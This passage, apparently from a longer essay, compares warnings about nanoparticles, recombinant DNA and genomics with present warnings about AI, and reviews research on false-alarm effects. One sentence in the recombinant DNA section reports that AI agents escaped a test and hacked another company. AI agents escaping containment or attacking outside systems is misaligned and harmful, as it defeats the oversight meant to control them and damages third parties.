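One of the first experiments caused a quarrel between Colvin and Eva Oberdörster, a toxicologist in Dallas. Oberdörster and one of Colvin's students put buckyballs from Rice into water containing largemouth bass, and after 48 and 96 hours they found signs of damage in the fishes' brains and gills. According to Oberdörster, Colvin refused to send more buckyballs because she disliked the results and did not want them made public. Colvin said she took her name off the paper because the data were too thin and because the experiment used uncoated buckyballs, which were not generally sold.

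Oberdörster published in 2004, and the *New York Times* ran a profile of her. Researchers later found that some of the toxic solvent used to get the buckyballs into water had stayed trapped among them and may have caused some of the damage. Both scientists had a reasonable scientific argument and something to gain from being early in a new field. Other laboratories could test the result by repeating the experiment without the solvent, but an outsider could not have settled the matter by comparing the scientists' motives.

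#### Safety by design

In its own study, published a few months later, Colvin's group tested buckyballs with different surface coatings on human cells. Some coatings made the buckyballs much less toxic, which meant that chemists could adjust their toxicity. The researchers suggested that toxic buckyballs might be useful for killing cancer cells or bacteria, and that coating the others could prevent unwanted harm.

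Colvin called this idea "safety by design", and it won over people who had disliked her warnings, including Smalley. Toxicologists were less happy and pointed out that engineers trying to make a safe material have a reason to conclude that it is safe. Colvin replied that toxicologists have a reason to find harm, since their funding depends on finding it.

Safety also became a selling point. Colvin noticed that researchers had begun to promote their own materials by pointing to the dangers of other people's. Someone who worked with gold particles could call them safe and mention that quantum dots, tiny crystals used in displays and medical imaging, often contain poisonous cadmium. Surber (2025) argues in *Too Enabling to Fail* that European governments have tied the safety of nanotechnology so closely to innovation that safety work has become part of the commitment to developing the technology.

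A company that makes safe nanoparticles profits from warnings about dangerous ones, much as a careful AI company profits from warnings about reckless rivals. The warnings about nanoparticles are easier to check, because an independent laboratory can buy both kinds and compare them.

### Two reports in 2004

After Prince Charles expressed concern about nanotechnology, the British government commissioned the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study it. Their working group included social scientists, philosophers and members of campaign groups as well as scientists and engineers. The academies published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies: opportunities and uncertainties* in July 2004.

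The academies thought most nanotechnology posed no new risks. They saw no sign that anyone could build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and they rejected calls for a moratorium. They worried mainly about free particles and nanotubes, which are hollow threads of carbon. They recommended that regulators treat these as new chemicals even when the same substance was already on sale in larger pieces. They also recommended that factories and laboratories handle them as if they were hazardous, and that companies avoid releasing them into the environment until scientists knew more.

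Swiss Re, which insures other insurance companies, published *Nanotechnology: Small matter, many unknowns* the same year. It feared a repeat of asbestos, which people had used for decades before insurers faced enormous claims from workers with lung disease and cancer. If a common nanoparticle turned out to be harmful, many companies might have to pay at once for injuries that had begun years earlier.

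An insurer that warns about a risk can use the fear to charge higher premiums, but it loses customers if it exaggerates the danger and has to pay the claims if it understates it. Swiss Re had no stake in making nanotechnology seem miraculous, so its warning was more independent of Colvin's than another nanotechnologist's would have been. The warning still relied mostly on analogy, because there was very little evidence about the particles themselves.

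### The nanotube experiments of 2008

In 2008, two groups produced better evidence by testing whether carbon nanotubes behave like asbestos. The most dangerous asbestos fibres are thin, durable and long. Immune cells normally swallow foreign particles, but they can't swallow a fibre much longer than themselves. Their repeated failed attempts cause lasting inflammation, which can eventually lead to mesothelioma, a cancer of the membrane around the lungs and other organs.

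Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and colleagues injected 50 micrograms of long, short or tangled nanotubes into the abdomens of mice, where the lining is similar to that of the chest cavity. For comparison, they gave other mice the same amount of long asbestos fibres, short asbestos fibres or soot-like carbon. They looked for inflammation after one day and for granulomas, small lumps of immune cells, after seven. The long nanotubes and long asbestos fibres caused both, while the short and tangled nanotubes caused very little of either.

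This design made the result persuasive. All the nanotubes were carbon, so the difference suggested that their shape caused the harm, as the theory about asbestos predicted. But the mice had not developed cancer after a week, and because the nanotubes were injected, the study did not test whether nanotubes that people inhale reach the membrane.

In Japan, Atsuya Takagi and colleagues used mice with only one working copy of p53, a gene that suppresses tumours. They injected each mouse with 3 milligrams of nanotubes, asbestos or buckyballs and followed the animals for about 25 weeks. Mesothelioma developed in 14 of the 16 mice given nanotubes, 14 of the 18 given asbestos and none of those given buckyballs. The experiment showed that nanotubes could cause the disease, but not how much risk a factory worker faced, because the dose was 60 times the one used in Edinburgh and the mice were unusually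 prone to cancer.

In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified one long, rigid type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, but it did not have enough evidence to classify the others. Between 2003 and 2014 the warning had narrowed from nanoscale materials in general to particular shapes and coatings. Most of the products that people worried about in 2003 did not look dangerous in 2014, but people who had handled nanotubes carefully because of the early warnings had been sensible to do so.

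### The revolt that never came

Colvin also testified that a new technology starts with a high "wow index" because people hear about its benefits. Then concerns emerge, and if its promoters handle them badly, "wow" turns to "yuck". Her example was genetically modified food, which she said had gone from "wow" to "yuck" to "bankrupt".

In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology, called this a folk theory, meaning a pattern that people use to guide their actions without checking it systematically. *Nanophobia-phobia?*, a blog post about the article, explains Rip's main objection, which is that people had criticized genetic engineering from the beginning, so there was no early period of uncritical enthusiasm for a backlash to end. Scientists had debated the dangers of recombinant DNA in the 1970s, long before modified food was on sale.

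The genetically modified food industry did not go bankrupt either. Many Europeans refused to eat its products, but by 2019 farmers worldwide were growing modified crops on nearly three times as much land as in 2003.

Colvin also blamed the modified food industry's troubles on a lack of public safety data. Mody (2008), in *The larger world of nano*, cites historical studies that point to other causes. Many opponents of modified food distrusted large companies, disliked globalization, and thought companies got the benefits while consumers bore whatever risks there were. The British government had also recently mishandled mad cow disease. If that is right, more safety data would not have saved the industry.

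Nanotechnologists who believed that public opinion would go from "wow" to "yuck" expected a revolt and kept looking for the event that would start it. Neither Joy's essay nor Crichton's novel *Prey* started one. In one survey, people who knew *Prey* had a better opinion of nanotechnology than those who didn't, though this may only mean that people who like technology read more novels about it. Those who knew the novel were also somewhat less willing to trust business leaders to reduce nanotechnology's risks.

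In 2006 about a hundred people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a cleaning spray called Magic Nano, and the maker recalled it. Many scholars expected this to trigger a public backlash against nanotechnology, but the public stayed calm, and German officials later found that the spray contained no nanoparticles. A Canadian campaign group called for a moratorium, and protesters disrupted public meetings in France in 2009 and 2010, but organized opposition was far smaller than the movement against genetically modified food.

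Rip called the scientists' worry "nanophobia-phobia", the fear of the public's fear. He had seen a similar worry in 1982, when he found that chemists expected the public to dislike chemistry much more than it did.

Supporters of Colvin's theory could answer that scientists prevented the revolt by listening to her and studying the risks openly. This is possible, but surveys showed that most people had heard little about nanotechnology, so they could hardly have been reassured by research into its risks. The government also spent less on safety research than it claimed. The US initiative reported $68 million for environmental, health and safety research in 2006. A review by the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, found that $55 million of this was for something else and that the initiative had overlooked another $8 million that did count, which made the true figure about $21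 million.

#### What scientists feared and what the public feared

A 2007 survey asked 1,015 US adults and 363 leading nanoscientists about the same risks:

| Possible effect of nanotechnology | Public | Nanoscientists |
|---|---|---|
| New health problems | 20% | 30% |
| Loss of privacy | 44% | 30% |
| Arms race | 33% | 15% |
| Loss of US jobs | 38% | 6% |

Scientists were more worried than the public about health, the opposite of what nanophobia-phobia would suggest. The gap of ten percentage points is too large to be due to chance if both samples were representative. In interviews about two years earlier, nanoscientists had insisted that such risks had no scientific basis, although only one of them had read any peer-reviewed research on the subject. The scientists interviewed were not the ones surveyed, so their answers cannot prove that scientists changed their minds, but some may have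 done so as the evidence came in.

In Donald MacKenzie's certainty trough, the people closest to a technology doubt it more than its committed users do. This pattern fits the answers about health but not those about jobs and privacy, where scientists had no special knowledge and were much less worried than everyone else.

### Why the narrower warning survived

The warning about particles had evidence behind it and the warning about grey goo did not, which helps to explain why the particle warning lasted. But people took the particle warning seriously before there was much evidence. Colvin's testimony and Swiss Re's report came years before the nanotube experiments, when nobody knew whether sunscreen particles were harmful.

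Colvin's warning may also have lasted because it asked for less than Joy's. Joy wanted scientists to stop some of their research, whereas Colvin wanted a few per cent of the budget. A funding agency could agree to her request without admitting that anything was wrong. *Contradictory intent?* (Fisher and Mahajan, 2006) finds a tension in the 2003 law between developing nanotechnology quickly and attending to society's concerns about it. Colvin's proposal allowed Congress to try to do both.

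The warning about particles also gave more people work to do than the warning about grey goo did. Toxicologists could get grants, and chemists could design safer materials. Regulators already had rules for chemicals, and insurers remembered asbestos. Work on grey goo was limited to a small institute founded by Drexler, which wrote safety guidelines for machines that nobody had built. On this view, the particle warning lasted because it created work, much as a promise does once funders accept it.

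Warnings about privacy and jobs help test these last two explanations. The public was more worried about both than about health, and studying them would not have required anyone to stop making nanoparticles. Many social scientists wanted the work. Yet for 2009 the US initiative planned to spend $76.4 million on environmental, health and safety research and $40.7 million on education, public outreach and all other research on society combined. A modest request and a profession ready to benefit were evidently not enough. Mody suggests that natural scientists concentrated on risks they could investigate in a laboratory.

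Testability is therefore the most convincing explanation for which warnings lasted, although the difference in testability was partly political. Researchers could not have tested grey goo on animals, but engineers could have examined whether assemblers were feasible. Congress had been considering a study of that question, and the industry successfully lobbied to remove it. Once nanoparticles were on the market, nobody could block research on them in the same way.

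Carbon nanotubes are the best evidence that whether a warning lasted depended more on whether it could be tested than on whether it suited the people working with the material. Colvin found that people who worked with quantum dots accepted the problem with cadmium and looked for ways around it, while those who worked with nanotubes were much more defensive. They had good reason to want the comparison with asbestos dropped. The comparison lasted because toxicologists in Edinburgh and Japan could obtain nanotubes and test them, whatever their makers thought.

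## Recombinant DNA and genomics: a costly pause and a market for risk

In the 1970s, molecular biologists warned about their own experiments. When they tested the warning, they found almost nothing to fear, whereas toxicologists who tested the warning about carbon nanotubes found harm. Even so, Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, writes that people hold up the biologists' conduct as "a precedent to celebrate and a model to emulate".

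The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Researchers cut DNA with enzymes, join a piece to a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) and put the plasmid into bacteria, which copy the foreign gene as they multiply. Biologists could use the technique to study one gene at a time, and companies later used it to make human insulin.

### The experiment Janet Mertz gave up

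In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, describes how Mertz mentioned the plan at a summer course and alarmed her instructor, Robert Pollack. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that bacteria carrying tumour genes could spread among people. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he agreed to hold off, and Mertz abandoned the project.

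In 1972 she discovered a much easier way to join pieces of DNA and used it to make plasmids that contained SV40 genes. If she had put them into bacteria, she might have been the first person to clone a gene, but she destroyed them in a steriliser instead.

In 1973, Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from Berg, and Herbert Boyer, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), used the method on bacterial genes, without a tumour virus. With John Morrow, another of Berg's students, they then put frog DNA into bacteria. Yi shows that this experiment encouraged both a promise and a warning. In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported that bacteria might grow large supplies of insulin for diabetics. Two months later a committee led by Berg asked scientists around the world to stop some of the work.

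In the committee's letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the dangers. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists would have to postpone or abandon worthwhile experiments. Cohen and Boyer were among the 11 signers, although they had been working with antibiotic resistance themselves. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists everywhere observed the pause.

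### Asilomar

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with a few lawyers and 16 journalists, to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels of precaution and a list of experiments that nobody should do yet:

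| Estimated risk | Main precautions | Typical experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates a mist | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes |
| Moderate | Gloves, low air pressure to keep microbes in, weakened bacteria | Cloning DNA from animal viruses, birds or mammals |
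| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of all waste | Some work with organisms that cause disease |
| Too high for now | None good enough | Cloning toxin genes or DNA from the most dangerous microbes |

The idea of using weakened bacteria was not completely new, but the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner's enthusiasm for it prompted much discussion at the meeting. If biologists could breed a strain that died outside the laboratory, an escape would matter much less. For some experiments, the rules that followed required a strain of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

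Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that only about four people raised their hands against the final statement. They included Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had both signed the 1974 letter. When Watson called for an end to the pause, the biochemist Maxine Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Watson still had a point, because the scientists were ranking dangers that nobody had measured.

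### Testing the fear

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, turned the Asilomar statement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Within six months they clearly needed revising. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson, then the NIH's director, admits that the molecular biologists who wrote them should have consulted more experts on infection. Those experts knew how unlikely the K-12 laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to start an epidemic.

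Yet the guidelines stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. Nobody had set a procedure for changing them, and by then the public was involved. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research, but none passed. An environmental group sued to stop all recombinant DNA work. Another lawsuit sought to block an NIH experiment meant to measure the danger.

The government won that case in March 1978. Researchers then put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. Bacteria that carried one copy of the viral DNA did not infect the animals, even when injected. The experiment tested Pollack's fear almost directly, although it covered only one virus.

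The NIH relaxed the rules in steps. A revised version took effect in January 1979, and *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists the later changes. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the precautions for many experiments with the K-12 strain, which about 80% of all studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. The biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell wanted to make the guidelines voluntary, but in February 1982 the NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

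According to *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995), scientists had done millions of recombinant DNA experiments by 1995 without any documented hazard to public health, and most of the work was no longer regulated. The precautions cannot explain much of that record, because the NIH had relaxed them before most of the experiments were done. The danger had been much smaller than people feared. The 1974 letter was still accurate, because it had claimed only that the danger was unknown.

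### Who paid and who profited

The pause lasted about seven months, but it affected some scientists far more than others. Berg's group had led the field and lost that lead to Cohen and Boyer. After Asilomar, researchers who worked on viruses or mammals needed special laboratories that were scarce and expensive. Some scientists had thought from the beginning that such sacrifices were too great. At a 1973 meeting, Francis Black of Yale argued that even if five or ten people died, controlling cancer might be well worth it.

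The people who called for caution also faced years of public argument. In March 1977, according to the magazine Distillations, a television interviewer asked Berg whether he regretted speaking out. Berg said it had been right at the time, but "I don't know what I would answer" if he had to do it again.

Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, four months after Cohen and Boyer had signed the letter. Yi quotes a February 1975 memo in which Niels Reimers, who ran the university's licensing office, reported a discussion about how Stanford's motives looked when it was seeking a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". Berg worried that publicity about the patent would disrupt the talks on safety, and most people at Asilomar seem not to have known about the application.

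Stanford's patent filing isn't good evidence that the warning was a commercial trick, although it looks bad. Stanford had to file when it did or lose its rights, because Cohen and Boyer had published their method a year earlier. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work, and the pause also covered Cohen's research on antibiotic resistance. Neither Mertz, who gave up the most, nor Morrow ever received legal credit for the invention. The patent eventually earned the two universities about $255 million.

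Once the patent became known, Cohen used the danger to help justify it. In 1976 he told critics that Stanford would require companies to follow the NIH guidelines as a condition of their licences, and that private ownership would therefore make the technology safer. AI companies make a similar argument when they say that careful people should control a dangerous technology. Yi finds little evidence that the patent controlled anyone. In early 1977 a UCSF researcher hurrying to clone the rat insulin gene used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory continued to study the results after discovering the mistake, though it later destroyed the clones. An observer in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

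Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976. The guidelines required the strictest type of laboratory for cloning the natural human insulin gene but did not restrict artificial genes, so Genentech's partners built one from chemicals. Bacteria were producing human insulin by September 1978. Yi argues that without Asilomar another group might have produced it first. The rules therefore helped Genentech, mainly because the artificial gene let it avoid their restrictions.

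### Who got to decide

Critics of Asilomar usually complain that scientists kept control by choosing what to discuss. Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The organizers considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but he wanted to talk about eugenics and about who should direct research, and they left him out. Cobb (2025) points out in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was also absent. On the third day the activist group Science for the People circulated a letter asking for public participation and a longer pause, but the conference did not formally discuss it.

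In *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argue that Asilomar narrowed the debate to the risks scientists knew best, which limited the kinds of regulation society could consider. Berg and Singer reply that the organizers deliberately left out the ethical questions because time was short and the applications were still speculative. That was a reasonable basis for leaving out human genetic engineering, which was decades away, but a weaker one for leaving out commerce, since Stanford had already filed its patent.

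The scientists also had an interest in protecting their independence. *Trust in Science*, a paper about the gene-editing method CRISPR, quotes Berg recalling later that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology", and treats this as a motive for the pause. But Berg and Singer describe such fears as a reaction to criticism of scientists in the 1970s, most of which came after the letter. The fear certainly had some effect at Asilomar. Fredrickson writes that when lawyers explained on the last evening how courts and government agencies might step in, the scientists became more determined to finish the work themselves.

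The scientists did not keep control for long. Toumey (2005), in *Narratives for Nanotech*, describes how people reasoned that if scientists had banned some of the research, all of it must be very dangerous. In 1976 the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings about a laboratory that Harvard was building, and the city council temporarily banned recombinant DNA work, then allowed it under local safety rules. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local regulation in the Boston area made the modern biotechnology industry possible there instead of holding research back. The area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

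Toumey argues that hype caused much of the fear because grand promises about recombinant DNA provoked equally extreme warnings. But the promises he quotes date from 1977, six years after Pollack telephoned Berg. The warnings came first, as they did with nanotechnology, so "wow" did not turn to "yuck". Toumey is more convincing about Cambridge, where residents already resented the universities over property and taxes, and the scientists' arrogance made things worse.

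### Promises about the genome

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, set out to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. When scientists announced a draft in June 2000, President Bill Clinton said it would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". Francis Collins, who led the public project, expected doctors to diagnose diseases genetically within ten years and new treatments to start arriving about five years later.

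In 1988 Watson, by then in charge of the NIH's genome research, promised to spend about 3% of the budget on studying the ethical, legal and social questions it raised, and the NIH later raised its share to 5%. Some critics called this programme alarmist, because they thought genetics raised no special problems. Others called it public relations, because they thought researchers were unlikely to criticise the genome project while it was paying them. Defenders answered that the programme supported independent work and had influenced policy. It could not stop or slow the project, but it did at least fund research on the social questions that Asilomar had left out.

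Neil Holtzman, a paediatrician at Johns Hopkins University, called the exaggeration of what genetics could do "genohype". In 2000 he and the psychologist Theresa Marteau argued that most common diseases depend on how people live and on many genes, each with a small effect, so a test for any one gene would predict little. Timothy Caulfield, a Canadian professor of health law, traced the exaggeration to commercial pressure and competition for grants as well as to journalists. Berg and Singer had already written in 1995 that reporters overstated findings "sometimes with the aid of scientists".

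Tania Bubela and Caulfield measured the problem in 2004. They compared 627 newspaper articles with the 111 scientific papers the articles reported on:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Newspaper articles with no exaggerated claims | 63% |
| Newspaper articles with slightly exaggerated claims | 26% |
| Newspaper articles with moderately or highly exaggerated claims | 11% |
| Newspaper articles that mentioned costs or risks | 15% |
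| Scientific papers that mentioned costs or risks | 5% |

Journalists exaggerated less than critics had assumed, and they mentioned risks more often than the scientists did. But the researchers judged each article against the scientific paper it covered, so a reporter who repeated a paper's exaggerated claims would count as accurate. The study also left out news that was not based on a paper, such as reports of Clinton's speech. It is good evidence that newspapers were not solely to blame for genohype, but weaker evidence that there was little of it.

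Holtzman and Marteau were largely right about the first decade. In a 2010 study that followed about 19,000 women for 12 years, Nina Paynter and colleagues found that 101 genetic variants previously linked to heart disease or its risk factors did not improve predictions of who would develop heart disease. Asking about family history worked better. Some treatments did arrive, though later than promised. In 2023 regulators in Britain and the United States approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease.

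### Myriad: selling a warning

Mutations in the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 greatly increase a woman's risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Myriad Genetics held patents on the genes and was the only company selling the full test in the United States, for nearly $3,000. From September 2002 to February 2003, it advertised the test to the public in Atlanta and Denver on television, on radio and in print. Drug companies had long advertised to patients, but nobody had advertised an established genetic test to the public before.

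The advertisements warned women that they might have inherited a high risk of cancer and offered a test to find out. The test was of little use to most women, because only a few in every thousand carry a high-risk mutation. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) noted that experts did not recommend screening the general population.

The CDC and state health departments surveyed women and doctors in Atlanta and Denver, where the campaign ran, and in two similar places where it did not, Seattle and Raleigh-Durham. Awareness of the test rose in Atlanta and Denver. Doctors there reported that patients asked more questions and requested more tests, and that they themselves ordered more tests. In all four places, many doctors did not know enough to advise their patients.

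Judy Mouchawar and colleagues studied referrals for genetic counselling at a large health provider in Denver. Referrals during the campaign were more than triple those of a year earlier, while the share of referred women who were likely to carry a mutation fell from 69% to 48%. For every 100 women referred before, about 344 were referred during the campaign. About 165 of them were at high risk, up from 69, and about 179 were at lower risk, up from 31, so the warning reached many women who needed it, but just over half of those referred probably did not.

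The warning itself was also somewhat inflated, though not by Myriad alone. Early estimates, made in good faith by scientists with no product to sell, put a BRCA1 carrier's risk of breast cancer by age 70 at about 85%. These estimates came from families with many cases, in which other causes may also have raised the risk. A broader analysis in 2003 put the risk at about 65%.

Myriad's campaign is better evidence that a warning can sell something than anything in the record on AI, because the CDC could compare cities with and without the campaign. But it worked by warning each customer of a personal danger and selling her a test for it. Someone who hears that AI may kill everyone has nothing comparable to buy. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos was more like Myriad's advertisements, since a company that feared hackers could use the model to look for flaws in its own software.

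### Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy tries to treat disease by giving patients working genes. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, had a mild form of a liver disorder that stops the body from getting rid of ammonia. He controlled it with drugs and a strict diet. In September 1999 he joined a University of Pennsylvania trial testing the safety of a treatment that might one day help babies with the fatal form. Doctors injected him with a modified cold virus carrying the missing gene, and he died four days later.

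Investigators found that earlier patients had suffered liver reactions that the researchers should have reported promptly, and that Gelsinger's ammonia level had been too high for him to take part. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after high doses of similar viruses. James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had founded a company, Genovo, that supplied about a fifth of the institute's budget and had rights to its discoveries. Wilson and the university both held shares in Genovo.

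The consent form had disclosed the financial interest. Wilson did not recruit or treat the patients. He said money had not influenced the trial, and nobody has shown that it did. But Gelsinger's father, who had at first defended the doctors, stopped believing them when he learned about the shares and the missing safety information. In 2005 the university paid more than $500,000 to settle the government's claims without admitting wrongdoing.

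The problem went beyond one laboratory. When the NIH asked other researchers using similar viruses about their trials, it learned of 691 serious adverse events. The researchers had reported only 39 of these as promptly as its rules required. Some of the events were unrelated to the treatment, but the public had been hearing about the promise of gene therapy without seeing much of the evidence about its risks. The advisory committee that had grown out of the 1974 letter had reviewed Gelsinger's trial in advance, but careful review did not remove the need for honest reporting afterwards.

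In 2018 Wilson resigned as an adviser to Solid Biosciences, a gene therapy company, because he was worried about high doses of a different virus, and published a study in which such doses severely harmed monkeys and piglets. Solid still went public the month he resigned. Two years later three boys died in another company's trial of a high-dose treatment. Wilson had other business interests in gene therapy, but he supported his warning with animal data that other scientists could examine.

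### Genetic discrimination

People also warned that insurers and employers would use genetic tests against those who took them. In one NIH study, almost a third of women offered a BRCA test declined it because they feared losing health insurance. Congress considered a ban on such discrimination for 13 years before it passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act in 2008, by 95 votes to 0 in the Senate and 414 to 1 in the House. The law covers health insurance and employment, but not life, disability or long-term care insurance.

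There was little evidence that such discrimination was common. In 2000, Mark Hall and Stephen Rich reported finding almost no well-documented cases of health insurers using healthy people's genetic test results. The best-known case involved an employer, a railway company that secretly tested workers with wrist injuries for a genetic condition and agreed in 2002 to pay $2.2 million. Supporters of the law could reasonably answer that few people had taken genetic tests yet and that it was better to act early.

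Unlike Myriad's advertisements, this warning kept customers away, so the biotechnology industry's trade association supported the law. The US Chamber of Commerce, which represents employers, opposed it. The industry acted out of self-interest, but it wanted to relieve the fear and had no reason to spread it.

The warning about genetic discrimination also depended on the promise of genetics, because insurers would want genetic information only if it predicted illness. It does this well for BRCA mutations and Huntington's disease but poorly for most common conditions. By the time the law passed, research was showing how little most single variants predict. Much of the fear of discrimination had rested on the same expectation of powerful tests that Holtzman called genohype.

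### What happened to trust

European surveys show that optimism about biotechnology fell during the 1990s, then rose again between 1999 and 2005, when about half of Europeans expected it to improve their lives. Genomic medicine was disappointing people during much of that recovery, which suggests that unmet promises do not always destroy trust. The arguments over genetically modified food probably affected the answers more than slow progress in medicine did.

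These surveys asked about the technology, though, not about whether people believed the scientists who promoted it or warned about it. Nobody seems to have questioned the same people before and after a failed promise about the genome. Gelsinger's death clearly damaged trust in gene therapy, but the case also involved hidden safety information and a financial interest, so it cannot show the effect of disappointment alone. Berg and Singer believe scientists benefited in the long run from being open about their fears of recombinant DNA. But they organized the effort they are praising, and the industry's later success may have improved its reputation more than the pause did.

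### How far AI is similar

Like today's AI developers, the recombinant DNA scientists understood the technology best, wanted it to succeed, and helped write the rules for it while some of them stood to make money. The patent shows that the same people can give a sincere warning and make a commercial plan within a few months.

Most signers of the 1974 letter had nothing to sell, and they stopped specific experiments that their colleagues knew they wanted to do. After the guidelines appeared, the NIH could cut off funding to any grantee who broke them. AI developers rely on private investors and paying customers, and none of them stopped work when the March 2023 letter called for a six-month pause. Anthropic says it has delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, but outsiders cannot easily tell how much the delay cost the company.

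The evidence on recombinant DNA and the evidence on AI have also moved in opposite directions. Biologists could test whether *E. coli* carrying polyoma virus DNA would infect a mouse, and the results gave regulators a reason to relax. That experiment is no guide to whether fears of AI will fade in the same way. No recombinant microbe had harmed the public when the NIH loosened its rules, but by December 2026 OpenAI's agents had already escaped a test and hacked another company, and Congress had not yet passed a law on frontier AI.

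## What unfulfilled and fulfilled predictions do to later warnings

Biologists warned in 1974 of a danger that never appeared, yet people still admire them for speaking up. AI executives have been judged more harshly. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, the freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) accuses them of raising false alarms for years to make their products look powerful. They said AI would take people's jobs and that terrible risks were imminent, and he says none of it has happened. He writes that "increasingly the public do not know what to believe".

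Jones's list of failures includes Bill Gates's claim in 2004 that spam would be gone in two years and Elon Musk's promise of a man on Mars within ten years. These were promises rather than warnings, and a mistake about spam is weak evidence of how well anyone judges AI. Jones thinks some dangers of AI are real, including systems that build biological weapons or attack infrastructure, and he fears exaggeration will stop people from taking them seriously.

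A more relevant case is Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. Hospitals still need radiologists, and in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, Bolt (2026) uses Hinton's admission of the mistake against AI "doomerism". In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. He accepts that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was sincere about the risk of extinction, but says Hubinger's 10% figure "seems plucked out of thin air".

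Critics who say AI companies are crying wolf may mean that people will stop listening to warnings, or that they should. Researchers in other fields have tested whether people do stop listening. Whether they should depends on why the harm predicted earlier did not happen.

### Shocks, tornadoes and icy roads

Psychologists call it the false-alarm effect when people respond less to a warning because earlier ones came to nothing. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz gave the classic account in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He told participants to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them with another. Physical signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were generally weaker the second time.

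Breznitz had long used this kind of threat to study fear. In *Termination of a stressful task reduces fear of an approaching shock*, Hess and Breznitz describe how 96 people waited six minutes for a shock they could not avoid. Half of them also did a stressful task that ended 30 seconds before the shock was due, and their heart rates then indicated less fear than the others'. Relief at finishing the task apparently made them less afraid of the shock. But participants in these experiments could take no precautions against the shock, so the experiments measured fear and not behaviour.

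About three in four tornado warnings issued in the United States have been false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared casualties from 1986 to 2004 across US regions with different false-alarm rates. After allowing for other influences, they found that expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher.

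Deaths are better evidence than what people say they would do. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe anyone ignoring a warning, and regions with many false alarms may differ in ways their statistics missed. Reducing false alarms can also mean missing more tornadoes. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor that this had happened because forecasters had begun to demand stronger evidence before issuing a warning (*Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*).

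Surveys disagree on whether false alarms make people less likely to act on tornado warnings. Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. However, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that a county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether residents of the southeastern United States took shelter. Residents did not know the ratio, and those who thought it was high were more likely to take shelter. For hurricanes, most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again, according to a 1991 review by Jay Baker.

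#### An experiment with stated probabilities

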